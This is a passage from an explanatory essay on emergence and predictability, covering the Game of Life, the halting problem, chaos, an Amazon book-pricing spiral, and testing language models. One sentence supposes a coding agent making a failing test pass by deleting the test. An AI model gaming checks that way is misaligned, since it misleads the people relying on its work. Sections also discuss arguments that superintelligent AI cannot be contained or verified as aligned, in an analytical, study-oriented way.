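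|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | 43.75% | about 2.9% |
| Births also with four living neighbours | 56.25% | 50.7% |
| Births and survival only with two | 31.25% | 27.1% |
| Births only with four, survival with one to four | 56.25% | 48.0% |

He also sketched a more detailed model, which divided the grid into empty, frozen and active areas, but he could not derive most of the required numbers from the rule. He proposes presuming that an emergent property is strongly emergent until somebody produces a model that predicts it from the parts, though he concedes that he has no definitive proof.

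The contrast in the table is interesting and calls for an explanation, but the failure of an estimate shows only that the estimate leaves something out. In this case we have a good idea what. Suppose that each cell is alive with probability p, independently of all the others, and let q = 1 − p. Adding up the ways for a cell to be alive at the next step gives the equation in *On patterns and dynamics of Rule 22 cellular automaton* (2020):

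next p = 84p³q⁶ + 56p⁴q⁵

The density then settles at 0.37 if it starts high enough. This calculation is more careful than Schmickl's, but it is also badly wrong. *Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state in the multiverse* (2014) compares the result with a simulated density of about 0.03, though it also finds that the method works well for many other rules. The method wrongly assumes that cells are independent of one another. Cells in the Game of Life form blocks, gliders and other patterns, so the state of one cell carries information about the cells around it. *Cellular Automata*, an introduction to such systems, recommends trying finer approximations that take local structure into account.

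Even if all such approximations failed, the density would not be strongly emergent in Broad's sense, because each of Schmickl's 3,030 runs derived a final density from the rule and a starting grid. His results are good evidence that the density is hard to get without simulation, which would make it weakly emergent. His proposed burden of proof would also make strong emergence far too easy to find, since every unsolved problem about a complex system would count as an example until somebody solved it.

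### What the halting problem and Rice's theorem prove

Bedau's claim about the R pentomino rests on experience, but mathematicians have proved that some questions about programs have no general method of solution. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

The proof supposes that such a program, H, exists and derives a contradiction. Using H, one could write another program, C, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. C then runs forever if H returns yes and stops if H returns no. When C is given its own text, it stops only if H has returned that it would not, and it runs forever only if H has returned that it would stop. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

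The result applies to the Game of Life because one can build a computer inside it. Glider guns, together with patterns that destroy gliders, can act as logic gates, and Conway proved that such gates can carry out any computation. Bedau points out that there is therefore no general method for telling whether a pattern will ever settle down.

Rice's theorem extends this to what programs compute. If some programs have a certain property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. An example about safety illustrates it. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then, only if M stops, prints instructions for making a poison. A perfect test for programs that print such instructions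 would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses the theorem to argue that nobody could build a general procedure for containing a superintelligent machine, because such a machine would run arbitrary programs and take the state of the world as its input. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, examines a 2021 version of this argument and concludes instead that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether one can determine that an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained.

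Some philosophers see strong emergence in these results. In *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*, Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes count a state as strongly emergent if no finite amount of computing power within the system could predict it. They allow that such a state might still follow logically from earlier ones, in which case Broad's archangel could deduce it. Their definition identifies a limit on predictors inside the universe, which is different from the irreducible novelty that Broad had in mind.

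### What the proofs leave open

The theorems are about methods that must work for every program, and do not imply that any particular program is beyond analysis. The program that adds 7 forever plainly never stops, and the R pentomino settles down even though no general method covers all patterns. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* mentions about 40 very small machines that researchers in 2016 believed, but had not proved, would run forever. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, finished analysing machines of that size in 2024.

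The theorems also don't apply in the same way to systems with limited memory. Schmickl's grid has 40,401 cells and so 2⁴⁰⁴⁰¹ possible states. A deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. In principle, one could therefore find out whether any pattern on this grid settles down by running it until a state recurs. This might take hopelessly long, since the number of states has more than 12,000 digits, but the question is still decidable.

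An engineer can also restrict which programs to accept. No checker can correctly sort every program into safe and unsafe, but one can approve the programs it can prove safe and reject all the others, including some harmless ones. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar approach. It uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and concludes that developers should build guarantees into a model's architecture instead of trying to add alignment to a finished model. It also calls for a constraint that ensures the model always reaches a final state in finitely many steps.

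It is easy to guarantee that a program stops, since a counter can shut it down after a fixed number of steps. Running the program on any given input will then eventually show what it does with that input, if the run includes everything else that affects the output. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, one could in principle check them all. Guaranteed stopping does not make the program safe, however, because it may do harm before it stops.

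### Small differences at the start

Chaos limits prediction in another way. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they affect everything, and Bedau counts this as one source of weak emergence among others. The logistic map, a formula that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another, shows how it happens:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.4, the next value is 4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.96. Here is what happens to that sequence and to one that starts 0.001 higher:

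| Step | Starting from 0.400 | Starting from 0.401 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.358 | 0.137 |
| 9 | 0.919 | 0.474 |
| 10 | 0.298 | 0.997 |

Small differences in the starting value roughly double at each step on average, so ten steps multiply them by about a thousand. Predicting ten steps further ahead therefore requires about three more decimal places of accuracy in the starting value. Someone who can measure that value to only three places can predict almost nothing about step 10.

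Someone who knows the starting value exactly can derive every later value without simulating the system, because this map has a formula for its value after n steps, sin²(2ⁿθ), where θ is the angle whose sine is the square root of the starting value. So a system can be chaotic without being weakly emergent. More precise measurement helps predict a chaotic system, but it can't remove the need to simulate a system that has no such shortcut.

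### Predicting an agent cleverer than oneself

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than humans, even if they know its goals. This limit comes from intelligence, not from computation. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

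The argument is plausible for someone working without help. A chess player who could always tell which move a grandmaster was about to make could play those moves and would be a grandmaster too. But the argument does not cover someone who has a copy of the system. An amateur can predict a chess program's next move by running the same program from the same position, without being brilliant at chess. The proof also concerns only the accurate prediction of all of a system's decisions. Many of them might still be predictable, and *On Controllability of AI* accepts that statistical forecasts may do better than chance.

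People can also predict an outcome without predicting the moves that lead to it. An amateur who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still be almost certain of losing. *FlyAI* (2024) compares this to forecasting a physical process without following every atom. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that intelligence is unpredictable in a different way from a random number generator. If the grandmaster's moves came from one, they would be just as hard to guess, but the amateur would probably win.

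This reply is right, but it offers limited reassurance. We can forecast the outcome only if we know what the agent is trying to achieve, and even then we can predict little about how it will do so. A reliable forecast of the outcome is therefore not enough when the danger lies in the method. For example, someone might be confident that a capable coding agent will make a failing test pass without knowing whether it will repair the program or delete the test.

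### One run settles one input

A language model's exact answer looks weakly emergent. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a longer answer takes more steps, and there is no known way to determine the answer without doing the full calculation. As with the R pentomino, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists.

Anyone can find out what a model will say in reply to a prompt by running it with the seed and other conditions fixed. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because each token takes a limited amount of arithmetic and developers can cap the length of the answer. But each run shows only how the model responds to one input.

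If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 (10⁵) tokens, a ten-token prompt has 10⁵ possibilities in each of ten places, which makes 10⁵⁰ possible prompts. Testing a billion of them every second would take 10⁴¹ seconds, more than 10²³ times the age of the universe. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only 100 tokens made sense in each place, there would be 10²⁰ prompts, and testing them at the same speed would take over 3,000 years. Real prompts are often far longer than ten tokens.

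Testing a language model is therefore sampling. Bedau describes the same approach in the Game of Life, where one runs many random starting grids and counts how many soon produce a glider to estimate the probability that a random grid will do so. The estimate may be very accurate, but one cannot learn from it whether a particular grid will produce a glider.

Passing every test only limits how high a model's failure rate is likely to be. If a model fails on a proportion p of prompts, the probability that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 tests and p of about 0.0003, this probability is 5%. So a model that passes all 10,000 could still fail on three in every 10,000 prompts, or 300 times a day in a service that answers a million prompts daily. This bound assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive, so it does not hold for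 a user who deliberately searches for a prompt that makes the model fail.

An engineer can answer some questions about a system for every possible prompt without running the model. If the software around a model cuts every answer off at 500 tokens, no prompt will produce a longer one. If an agent has no access to a company's payment system, directly or through any other tool, no prompt can make it send a payment. The engineer can establish both facts by reading a small amount of ordinary code and a list of permissions.

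## The narrow practical definition, term by term

In the narrow sense, a system's behaviour is emergent when nobody could reliably predict it from the component specifications under real conditions. An engineer makes this kind of prediction when they read a list of permissions and conclude that an agent cannot send payments.

Engineers have used the word in roughly this way for twenty years. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), Mogul used it for surprises in complex systems that are hard to foresee from their components' behaviour, and called for tools to anticipate and diagnose the unwanted cases. Slides from NIST (2006), the US standards institute, define emergent behaviours as coherent properties of a whole system that one cannot deduce directly by analysing individual components. Rushby defines emergent misbehaviour as failures of complex systems "not predicted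 from their components, interactions, or design".

Some cases count as emergent under one of these wordings but not another. If a designer notices that two parts will interfere with each other, the resulting failure is not emergent under Rushby's wording, which includes interactions among the things to predict from. It might still be emergent under Mogul's, which mentions only components. Rushby's phrase "not predicted" also covers failures that nobody tried to predict, whereas the narrow definition requires that nobody *could* have predicted the failure.

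This difference matters for the Boeing 737 MAX, which *Examples of Emergent Safety-Related Properties* (Ladkin, 2022) lists as a case of emergence. The hazard analysts recognised that a fault in MCAS, flight-control software, could make the aircraft's pitch trim (the setting that holds the nose up or down) move uncontrollably. They assumed that pilots could then pull a circuit breaker and wind the trim back by hand, but winding it back turned out to be almost impossible when strong forces were acting on the controls. Ladkin adds that people had known about this effect since the 1960s. The analysts could have predicted the problem, so under the narrow definition it was an oversight rather than emergence.

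### A $23.7 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, Amazon listed 17 copies of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. The cheapest used copy cost $35.54, and the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Eisen (2011) describes reloading the page until he had worked out how the two sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, set their prices.

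Once a day, profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's changed to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Eisen thought that profnath wanted to offer the cheapest new copy. He guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and needed a margin because it would have to buy one elsewhere if anybody ordered it.

Either rule is harmless if the other seller's price stays put. With bordeebook fixed at $100, profnath would charge $99.83 for ever, and with profnath fixed at $100, bordeebook would charge $127.06. When both rules run, each round multiplies the price by both numbers:

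0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The price therefore grows by about 27% a round and doubles in about three rounds. Starting from the $1,730,045.91 that profnath was asking when Eisen first saw the page, the two rules give these prices for bordeebook:

| Rounds since the first sighting | Price calculated from the rules | What Eisen saw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,198,177 | over $2 million |
| 1 | $2,788,232 | nearly $2.8 million |
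| 2 | $3,536,674 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,690 | $23,698,655.93, the peak |

The last figure is closer than one could expect, because Eisen gives profnath's multiplier to only four decimal places, and over ten rounds the rounding alone could have caused an error of about $12,000. He also estimated both multipliers from the prices themselves. But someone who had seen the two rules beforehand would have needed only one multiplication to know that the price would rise without limit.

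Given profnath's discount, even a small markup by bordeebook, anything above 0.17%, would have sent the price upwards. Hern (2012), in *Robo-pricing gone wrong*, quotes a Financial Times report that sellers can also have software keep their price, for example, $1 below their rivals'. If profnath had used that rule against bordeebook's actual markup, the price would still have spiralled upwards once bordeebook's price was above about $4.70.

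On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, as its rule required. Prices then began to climb again, and Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price at $237.19 on 23 April. The old rules would have given bordeebook about $217 after two rounds and $275 after three, so one of the sellers had probably changed something.

The spiral was therefore not emergent for anyone who knew both rules. Each seller presumably knew only their own rule, which was not enough to calculate the price. A careful seller might still have asked what would happen if a rival's price depended on theirs. They could then have foreseen the danger of a spiral, though not its speed or when it would start.

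### Behaviour, reliability and real conditions

Anyone claiming emergence has to specify a behaviour in as much detail as their purpose requires. For example, a bookseller needs to know whether a price might exceed $1,000, but seldom needs a forecast to the nearest cent.

The narrow definition doesn't depend on whether anyone intended the behaviour. People can often predict side effects they didn't design, and a developer may want a model to learn a skill without knowing whether training will produce it. *How to Extend the Abstraction Refinement Model for Systems with Emergent Behavior* (2022), by contrast, cites an informal definition of emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody designed, whether it is beneficial, detrimental or neutral. The narrow definition also doesn't require the behaviour to be bad. *Looking back and forward* (2024), a review of research on "systems of systems", which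 combine independently run systems, says these systems rely on emergent behaviour for their unique capabilities. It also reports the view that such behaviour can be deducible even if it is unexpected. Deducible behaviour is emergent in the narrow sense only if the deduction is too hard to do in practice.

A prediction is reliable if it would keep coming true in similar cases and is specific enough that it could be wrong. Someone has to choose how much error to accept, based on what the prediction is for.

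Real conditions include ordinary mishaps that a test may leave out. LibreTexts' *War Stories* gives an example from a network laid out like a tree. When a computer sends a message addressed to everyone, the network passes it up to the root, which sends it back down every branch. If somebody has unplugged a cable, the message reflects off the loose end and comes back looking like a new message for everyone. The nearest node forwards it to the root, which sends it down again, and the cycle repeats as fast as the network can carry the message. A test with every cable plugged in would never reveal this. The two facts behind the failure are simple, but they might well be in different documents, because one is about electrical signals in cables and the other is about routing messages.

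### Three specifications of one AI system

For an AI system, the verdict depends heavily on what counts as the specification. ChatGPT's goblin habit can serve as a test case.

The first term is the full parameters, along with the code that runs them. Anyone who had these could have run the model on a few thousand typical prompts before release and counted how often goblins appeared. If running a copy counts as predicting, very few habits of a finished model are emergent by this standard, provided that the prompts resemble what users will ask. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, reach the opposite conclusion from the same kind of specification. They call neural networks that recognise handwriting emergent, even for an observer who knows every weight, because the observer cannot predict how the network will classify new patterns "without exact computation". The narrow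 definition counts that computation as prediction, just as it counts a trial run in a closed test environment.

Before training, a developer has only the architecture, the data and the objective. ChatGPT's objective included the reward signal that favoured goblins, so a developer who had checked it could have predicted more goblins in the model's output, but probably not how many more. If emergence is judged against what the developer has before training, only the size of the increase was emergent.

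An engineer at another company who connects the finished model to a search tool and a customer database has the documentation and a test record. Documentation rarely lists a model's verbal tics, so an engineer who hadn't run their own tests would not have expected the goblins.

What counts as a component also depends on who is building the system. Ronald and Sipper imagine an engineer who uses simulated evolution to produce a robot that clears rubbish from office floors at night. Tests show that it picks up 72% of the items, but the engineer cannot explain this in terms of its sensors and motors. For the engineer, the 72% is a fact about the whole system that could not be learned from the parts. For a building manager who combines the robot with automatic doors and a lift, it is part of a component's specification. The figure may also be useless in another building, because the engineer can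 only adapt the robot to new surroundings by evolving it again.

The most useful specification for a safety decision is the one available to the person making the decision, which for many AI products means the documentation and test record. A company could abuse this definition by not reading the documentation and then calling any failure "emergent". The specification should therefore include whatever the company could have found out with reasonable effort, by asking the supplier or running its own tests.

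### From surprise to a recorded forecast

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed an earlier test for researchers who build lifelike software and robots. They noticed that when a bank's accounting program does something odd, the programmer starts debugging, but when a group of simulated creatures does, researchers may record "emergent behavior" and move on. Their test has three conditions:

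- **Design.** The designer describes local interactions between the parts in one language, such as "turn right on a white square".
- **Observation.** An observer who fully understands the design describes the behaviour of the whole in a different language, such as "it builds a road".
- **Surprise.** The connection between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

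Langton's ant, a simulated ant that moves one square at a time on a grid, passes the test. If it lands on a black square, it paints the square white and turns left. If it lands on a white square, it paints the square black and turns right. Eventually it starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that extends forever in one direction. A robot programmed to seek walls and avoid obstacles ends up following walls, but it fails the test because anyone who knows how it was programmed can readily work out that it will do so. Simulated flocks of birds passed when they first appeared in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues say one could now argue that they fail, because their use in computer graphics has made them familiar.

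The weakness of this test is that people differ in what surprises them, and most are easily surprised. Ronald and colleagues try to allow for this by asking how quickly the surprise wears off. They also mention that a researcher might document their expectations before the experiment. This second idea can be turned into a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings:

1. Name the behaviour and decide how to measure it.
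2. List the component specifications and describe the real conditions.
3. Write down a forecast, including how much time and testing went into it.
4. Choose the largest error that would be acceptable.
5. Run the system in its real setting, with few users at first, and compare the result with the forecast.

Suppose, for example, that a shop connects a language model to its refund system. The engineers use the model's test record and the shop's refund rules to forecast that it will wrongly approve 2% of requests, and they decide to accept an error of up to one percentage point. If the model wrongly approves 2.4% of the first 10,000 requests, the forecast was good enough, but a rate of 6% would be a candidate for emergence. The trial has to be large enough to tell these outcomes apart. If the true rate is 2%, chance typically moves the result by about 0.14 points in 10,000 requests, but by 1.4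 points in 100, which is more than the engineers' tolerance.

This procedure can refute a claim of emergence more firmly than it can support one. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* measured unpredictability by Q, the error of the best forecast anyone could make within a budget. A behaviour is emergent in the narrow sense if Q exceeds the tolerance. A forecast that keeps succeeding shows that Q is within the tolerance, which refutes the claim. A failed forecast might only mean that the forecasters did a poor job, so how strongly it supports the claim depends on how thorough they were. Asking a second team to forecast independently from the same specifications would help check whether the first team's work was at fault.

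The procedure could also miss a behaviour that nobody thought to measure. The shop's engineers might forecast the refund rate perfectly but not think to check whether the agent emails customers about their personal lives. One partial remedy is to forecast the complete list of things the agent will do, such as looking up orders, issuing refunds and replying to the customer who wrote in. Anything else the agent does then counts as a forecasting error, even if nobody had imagined it.

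### Four hard cases

The definition should let forecasters give probabilities, because otherwise it would count the output of a random number generator as emergent. If a program outputs random digits from 0 to 9, nobody without the seed can guess the next one more than 10% of the time, even though the program does exactly what its manual promises. The manual supports a forecast of 10% for each digit, which means about 1,000 sevens in 10,000 draws, and chance will seldom move the count by more than 60. A run with 1,400 sevens would contradict the forecast. The tolerance should therefore apply only to error beyond the randomness that the specifications declare. Ryan (2007), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, gets a similar result from a different definition, under which independent parts cannot produce emergent properties because no structure connects them.

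Ordinary bugs are harder to separate from emergence. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a collection of student reviews of Mogul's paper, says the difference remains unclear. He argues that software usually has an author who can see the whole system, so an architect who cannot predict its behaviour has in effect built a buggy system. His argument overlooks systems like the booksellers', where two companies wrote the rules and neither could see the whole. But he is right that the definition alone doesn't exclude bugs. If a function's documentation promises to round to the nearest cent and the function always rounds down, a forecast based on the documentation will fail.

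Checking each part against its specification therefore helps locate the source of a failed forecast. If a part did not behave as specified, its specification was false and that part is at fault. If every part did and the forecast still failed, the problem is in how the parts combined. Both of the booksellers' programs multiplied correctly, so replacing either with a flawless copy would have changed nothing. The check is less useful for language models, because their documentation is seldom definite enough to test their behavior against.

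A traffic jam that planners foresee is not emergent under the narrow definition. Suppose a bridge can carry 1,800 cars an hour and planners expect 2,400 to arrive between eight and nine. They can predict a queue of about 600 cars at nine o'clock. Some definitions would still count the queue as emergent, because nobody designed it and no single car has one. Rushby points out that traffic jams look emergent until one adds a rule to the model that in heavy traffic, faster cars cannot overtake slower ones and have to brake. More sophisticated models even predict phantom jams, in which waves of braking move through the traffic.

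The last case is a behaviour that somebody has since explained. James Tavares, another student in *11/3 Reviews*, reports that Mogul warned against saying that a behaviour is not emergent because one can explain it. Tavares was inclined to say so anyway. He expected programmers to learn from each failure, which would keep changing what counts as emergent. Both have a point, because whether a behaviour is emergent depends on what people could predict at the time. A later explanation cannot change that for the original incident. But if the explanation applies more widely and lets people predict the same behaviour in the next system, the behaviour will not be emergent there.

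### Is it only a name for ignorance?

Rushby says that emergent misbehaviour is probably "just unexpected" rather than emergent, and he traces all its causes to ignorance. Ryan similarly calls a weakly emergent property a limitation of the observer, and quotes the systems theorist Weinberg's remark that a property can be emergent to one observer and predictable to another. If so, people who call a behaviour emergent may be describing only their own ability to predict it, not the system.

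The narrow definition is certainly relative, but what it depends on is information, and anyone can check what follows from a given piece of information. One of Ryan's own examples shows this well. In a secret-sharing scheme, several people each hold a number, and only a large enough group of them can recover the secret. Here is a tiny version for two people, using arithmetic that wraps round at 11, so that 13 becomes 2. The secret is 7. We choose 3 at random and calculate the shares:

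- Anna's share: 7 + 3 × 1 = 10
- Ben's share: 7 + 3 × 2 = 13, which becomes 2

Anna knows the method but not the random number. Her share of 10 is compatible with every possible secret from 0 to 10, because for each secret some random number would give her that share. No amount of intelligence or computing power would help her. With Ben's share, she can subtract 10 from 2 to get −8, which wraps round to 3, and then subtract 3 from 10 to get the secret, 7. Arithmetic, not Anna's state of mind, makes the secret unpredictable from one share and easy to work out from two.

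Most engineering cases are less clear-cut, because a seller can guess something about a rival's pricing rule while Anna can learn nothing about the secret, but the same reply applies. Other people can test the claim "Nobody could predict this from these documents with a month's work." It is also a claim about ignorance, and an engineer about to release a product needs to know how much ignorance there is and which missing document would reduce it. Rushby himself thinks it may be useful, in sufficiently complicated settings, to treat these failures as different in kind from the usual ones.

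The objection does rule out concluding that a system has new powers or a mind of its own just because its behaviour is emergent in the narrow sense. Someone with a better specification might find the same behaviour completely unsurprising.

### Is it too broad?

Almost every complicated product does something its makers could not have predicted. If all such behaviour counts as emergent, the word may be too broad to be useful. Naming the behaviour, setting a tolerance and checking each part against its specification already rule out much of it, including most trivial surprises and ordinary bugs.

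Ryan's work suggests a further restriction. He looks for the smallest set of parts that still has the property. A key's ability to open a door, for example, belongs to the key and the lock together, and he thinks attributing it to the key alone is a mistake. An engineer can apply the same idea by removing parts one at a time or holding them fixed. Fixing either bookseller's price stops the spiral, so the spiral belongs to the pair. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice with and without its connection to a hospital's booking system, the connection isn't responsible. The advice may still be emergent for the chatbot's developer, whose components include the training data and the objective, but the hospital should treat it as a defect in a part it bought.

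Many failures of AI systems will still count as emergent after all these checks. Ronald and Sipper recommend that companies review their testing stringently before they sell any product that contains emergent technology. Such products were fairly unusual when they wrote, but today the rule would apply to nearly everything built on a language model, so a company cannot use the label alone to decide which product to worry about first. The size of the forecast error and the harm it could do are a better guide. A shop whose refund forecast was wrong by four percentage points has a more urgent problem than one whose forecast was wrong by one and a half, even if both errors exceeded the same tolerance.

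## Emergence as a new level of description

Complexity scientists, who study systems of many interacting parts, often say a system has emergent properties when a few summary variables are enough to forecast what it will do. Emergence in this sense makes a system easier to predict, because one can ignore most of the detail. For example, an economist can make a usable, though imperfect, forecast of a recession from unemployment, interest rates and share prices, without tracking every worker and shop.

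The physicist Philip Anderson defended the importance of such higher levels in his 1972 article *More Is Different*. He accepted that large things obey the same fundamental laws as small ones, but denied that knowing these laws is enough to work out how large things behave. One of his main reasons was broken symmetry, which a magnet illustrates. The laws that govern iron atoms favour no direction in space, yet the north pole of a magnetised piece of iron points one particular way. To predict how the magnet will affect a compass needle, one needs to know its direction of magnetisation, a fact about the whole piece that the laws for atoms do not supply. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, take "different" in Anderson's title to refer to new variables of this kind and the rules by which they change.

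### From molecules to fluids

A litre of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁵ molecules. Giving the position and velocity of each takes six numbers, or about 2 × 10²⁶ in all. Fluid dynamics uses far fewer numbers by dividing the water into small regions, each containing a great many molecules, and describing each region by averages such as density, pressure and speed of flow. Its equations predict later averages from the present ones without tracking individual molecules. Scientists call this coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables that still predict what the system does.

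Krakauer and colleagues hold that any claim of emergence requires a coarse-graining that gives a shorter description of the system and still predicts its behaviour. They consider this necessary but not sufficient. The condition does not require a sudden change or a surprised observer.

Most ways of discarding detail about a system leave too little information to predict what it will do. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, point out that one can predict the Earth's path round the Sun from the position and momentum of its centre of mass and those of the other bodies in the solar system, without any other information about the Earth's particles. But the positions without the momenta are not enough to predict where the Earth will go next.

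Their test for a good summary compares two ways to make a forecast. We can summarise the system's present state and use the higher-level rule to work out the next summary, or we can let the detailed system run and summarise the result. The higher-level theory emerges from the lower-level one if both ways give the same answer, at least approximately and within some range of conditions.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a 2024 survey, gives an example of a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to any of those three with equal probability. Once in state 4, it stays there. If we call the first three states group A and the fourth group B, the higher-level rule is that A leads to A and B leads to B. Applying this rule always gives the same group as running the four-state system and then grouping the result.

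Suppose we instead put states 1 and 2 in group C, and states 3 and 4 in group D. This grouping fails because the system stays in D one time in three from state 3, but always from state 4. Someone who knows only that the system is in D can't tell which probability applies.

Carroll and Parola use their test as the starting point for a classification:

| Type | How the summary relates to the details | Example |
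|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | It summarises a system that has no natural division into parts | Classical mechanics as an approximation to quantum mechanics |
| 1a, direct | Each large part consists of particular small parts, and a short formula gives the summary | Fluids |
| 1b, incompressible | The same, but the formula has to be long | Gliders in the Game of Life |
| 2, nonlocal | Some summary variables depend on widely scattered parts | A treaty between countries |
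| 3, augmented | Some higher-level variables do not depend on the details at all | Some theories of consciousness |

Only the last type is close to strong emergence. In the others, the detailed state determines everything, and a computer could in principle derive the higher-level behaviour from it. Carroll and Parola see no reason in current physics to expect augmented emergence among particles.

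Their distinction between types 1a and 1b is meant to avoid relying on surprise. It depends on the length of the shortest program that turns detailed states into summaries. For the density of a fluid, the program is short: count the molecules in a region, multiply by the mass of one, and divide by the volume. For gliders, the program has to list the arrangements of cells that count as a glider. People tend to find this second kind more surprising, but the length of the program doesn't depend on their reactions. No general method can compute that length exactly, but it can be estimated.

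### How much a summary adds

A good summary of a system saves effort, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel claims that it can also contain more information about causes than the full details. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures this with "effective information", which is how much knowing the starting state reduces our uncertainty about the next state, on average, if we put the system into each of its states with equal probability. It is measured in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers.

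In the four-state system, all four next states are equally likely if we don't know the starting state. Learning that the system started in state 1 leaves three possibilities, which is worth log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The same is true of states 2 and 3. Learning that it started in state 4 leaves only one possibility, which is worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The average is

(0.415 + 0.415 + 0.415 + 2) / 4 ≈ 0.81 bits.

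In the summary, A and B are equally likely, and the starting group determines the next one. Knowing the starting group therefore gives us 1 bit of information, about 0.19 bits more than we get from the detailed description. Hoel calls this increase "causal emergence".

He explains it as a trade-off between size and reliability. A description with four states could give at most 2 bits, but the detailed description gives only 41% of that because movement among the first three states is random. The summary can give at most 1 bit, and it gives the full bit. The contrast grows with the number of interchangeable states. If group A had 999 states instead of three, the detailed description would give about 0.01 bits, while the summary would still give 1.

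The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects that this gain comes from changing the starting probabilities halfway through. If all four states are equally likely, the groups aren't, because A contains three of the states. Hoel nevertheless makes the groups equally likely when he measures the summary. If we apply the same starting probabilities to both descriptions, the difference vanishes:

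| Starting probabilities | Detailed description | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 for each state (so 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B) | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/2 for each group (so 1/6 for each state in A and 1/2 for state 4) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the detailed figure in the first row with the summary figure in the second. Within a single row, the summary figure can never exceed the detailed one in any system, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out the group.

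Hoel uses equal probabilities so that, as in a randomised trial, the result reflects what each state does and not how often it occurs. Hoel (2021), in *A primer on causal emergence*, replied that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. A later paper from his side of the debate, *Consilience in Causation*, reports that causal emergence also appears with more than a dozen other measures of causation, so the gain is unlikely to be a quirk of one formula. This doesn't change the figures in the table. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* states that there is no empirical basis for preferring equal probabilities to any others. A safety engineer usually has a reason to prefer unequal ones, since some inputs are far more common than others under real conditions.

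Hoel has since revised his theory in *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), where he claims to identify which levels of a system contribute irreducibly to its causal workings. His main defence is that prediction and causation are different. One could in theory predict a thermostat's reading from the positions and motions of all the particles in the room, but he regards this as a poor way to understand what causes the reading. This is a reasonable point about explanation, but in making it he concedes that the details would be enough for a prediction. Even in the original theory, the parts completely determine what happens at the higher level (*Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, 2013), so causal emergence is not strong emergence.

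The summary in the four-state example is useful even when it adds no information about the future. In the first row of the table, both descriptions give 0.81 bits of information about the future, but recording which of four equally likely states the system is in takes 2 bits, while recording the group takes only 0.81 bits on average. The statistician Cosma Shalizi bases a definition of emergence on this kind of efficiency. In his definition, higher-level variables emerge from lower-level ones if they are determined by the lower-level ones and can be predicted more efficiently.

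Calculating effective information requires knowing both the detailed rules and the right way to group the states. Researchers seldom know both. The developers of a language model have the detailed rules, but they don't know in advance how to group the states.

### What would count as emergence in a language model

Programmers build all software with higher levels of description, so someone can use a spreadsheet without thinking about the computer's circuits. If the minimum condition were sufficient, every spreadsheet would be emergent. Krakauer and colleagues respond to this problem by distinguishing two kinds of system.

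In a "knowledge-out" system, many simple parts following simple rules produce something complicated. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms fit together. Nobody designed or trained the atoms to do this. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, much of the structure comes from a complicated environment. An impressive skill in a language model may therefore have come from its training text rather than from new organisation in the network.

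Krakauer and colleagues accept that knowledge-in systems can have emergent properties, such as the flocking of birds that evolved to respond to their neighbours. But they think that showing emergence requires identifying both the local mechanism and the property of the whole, and that a model's outward behaviour can't establish either. A large enough network might match the world detail by detail without forming any summary of it.

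They list five conditions, and say that the term usually applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simple description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation calls for a new description.
- Compression: the system forms condensed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
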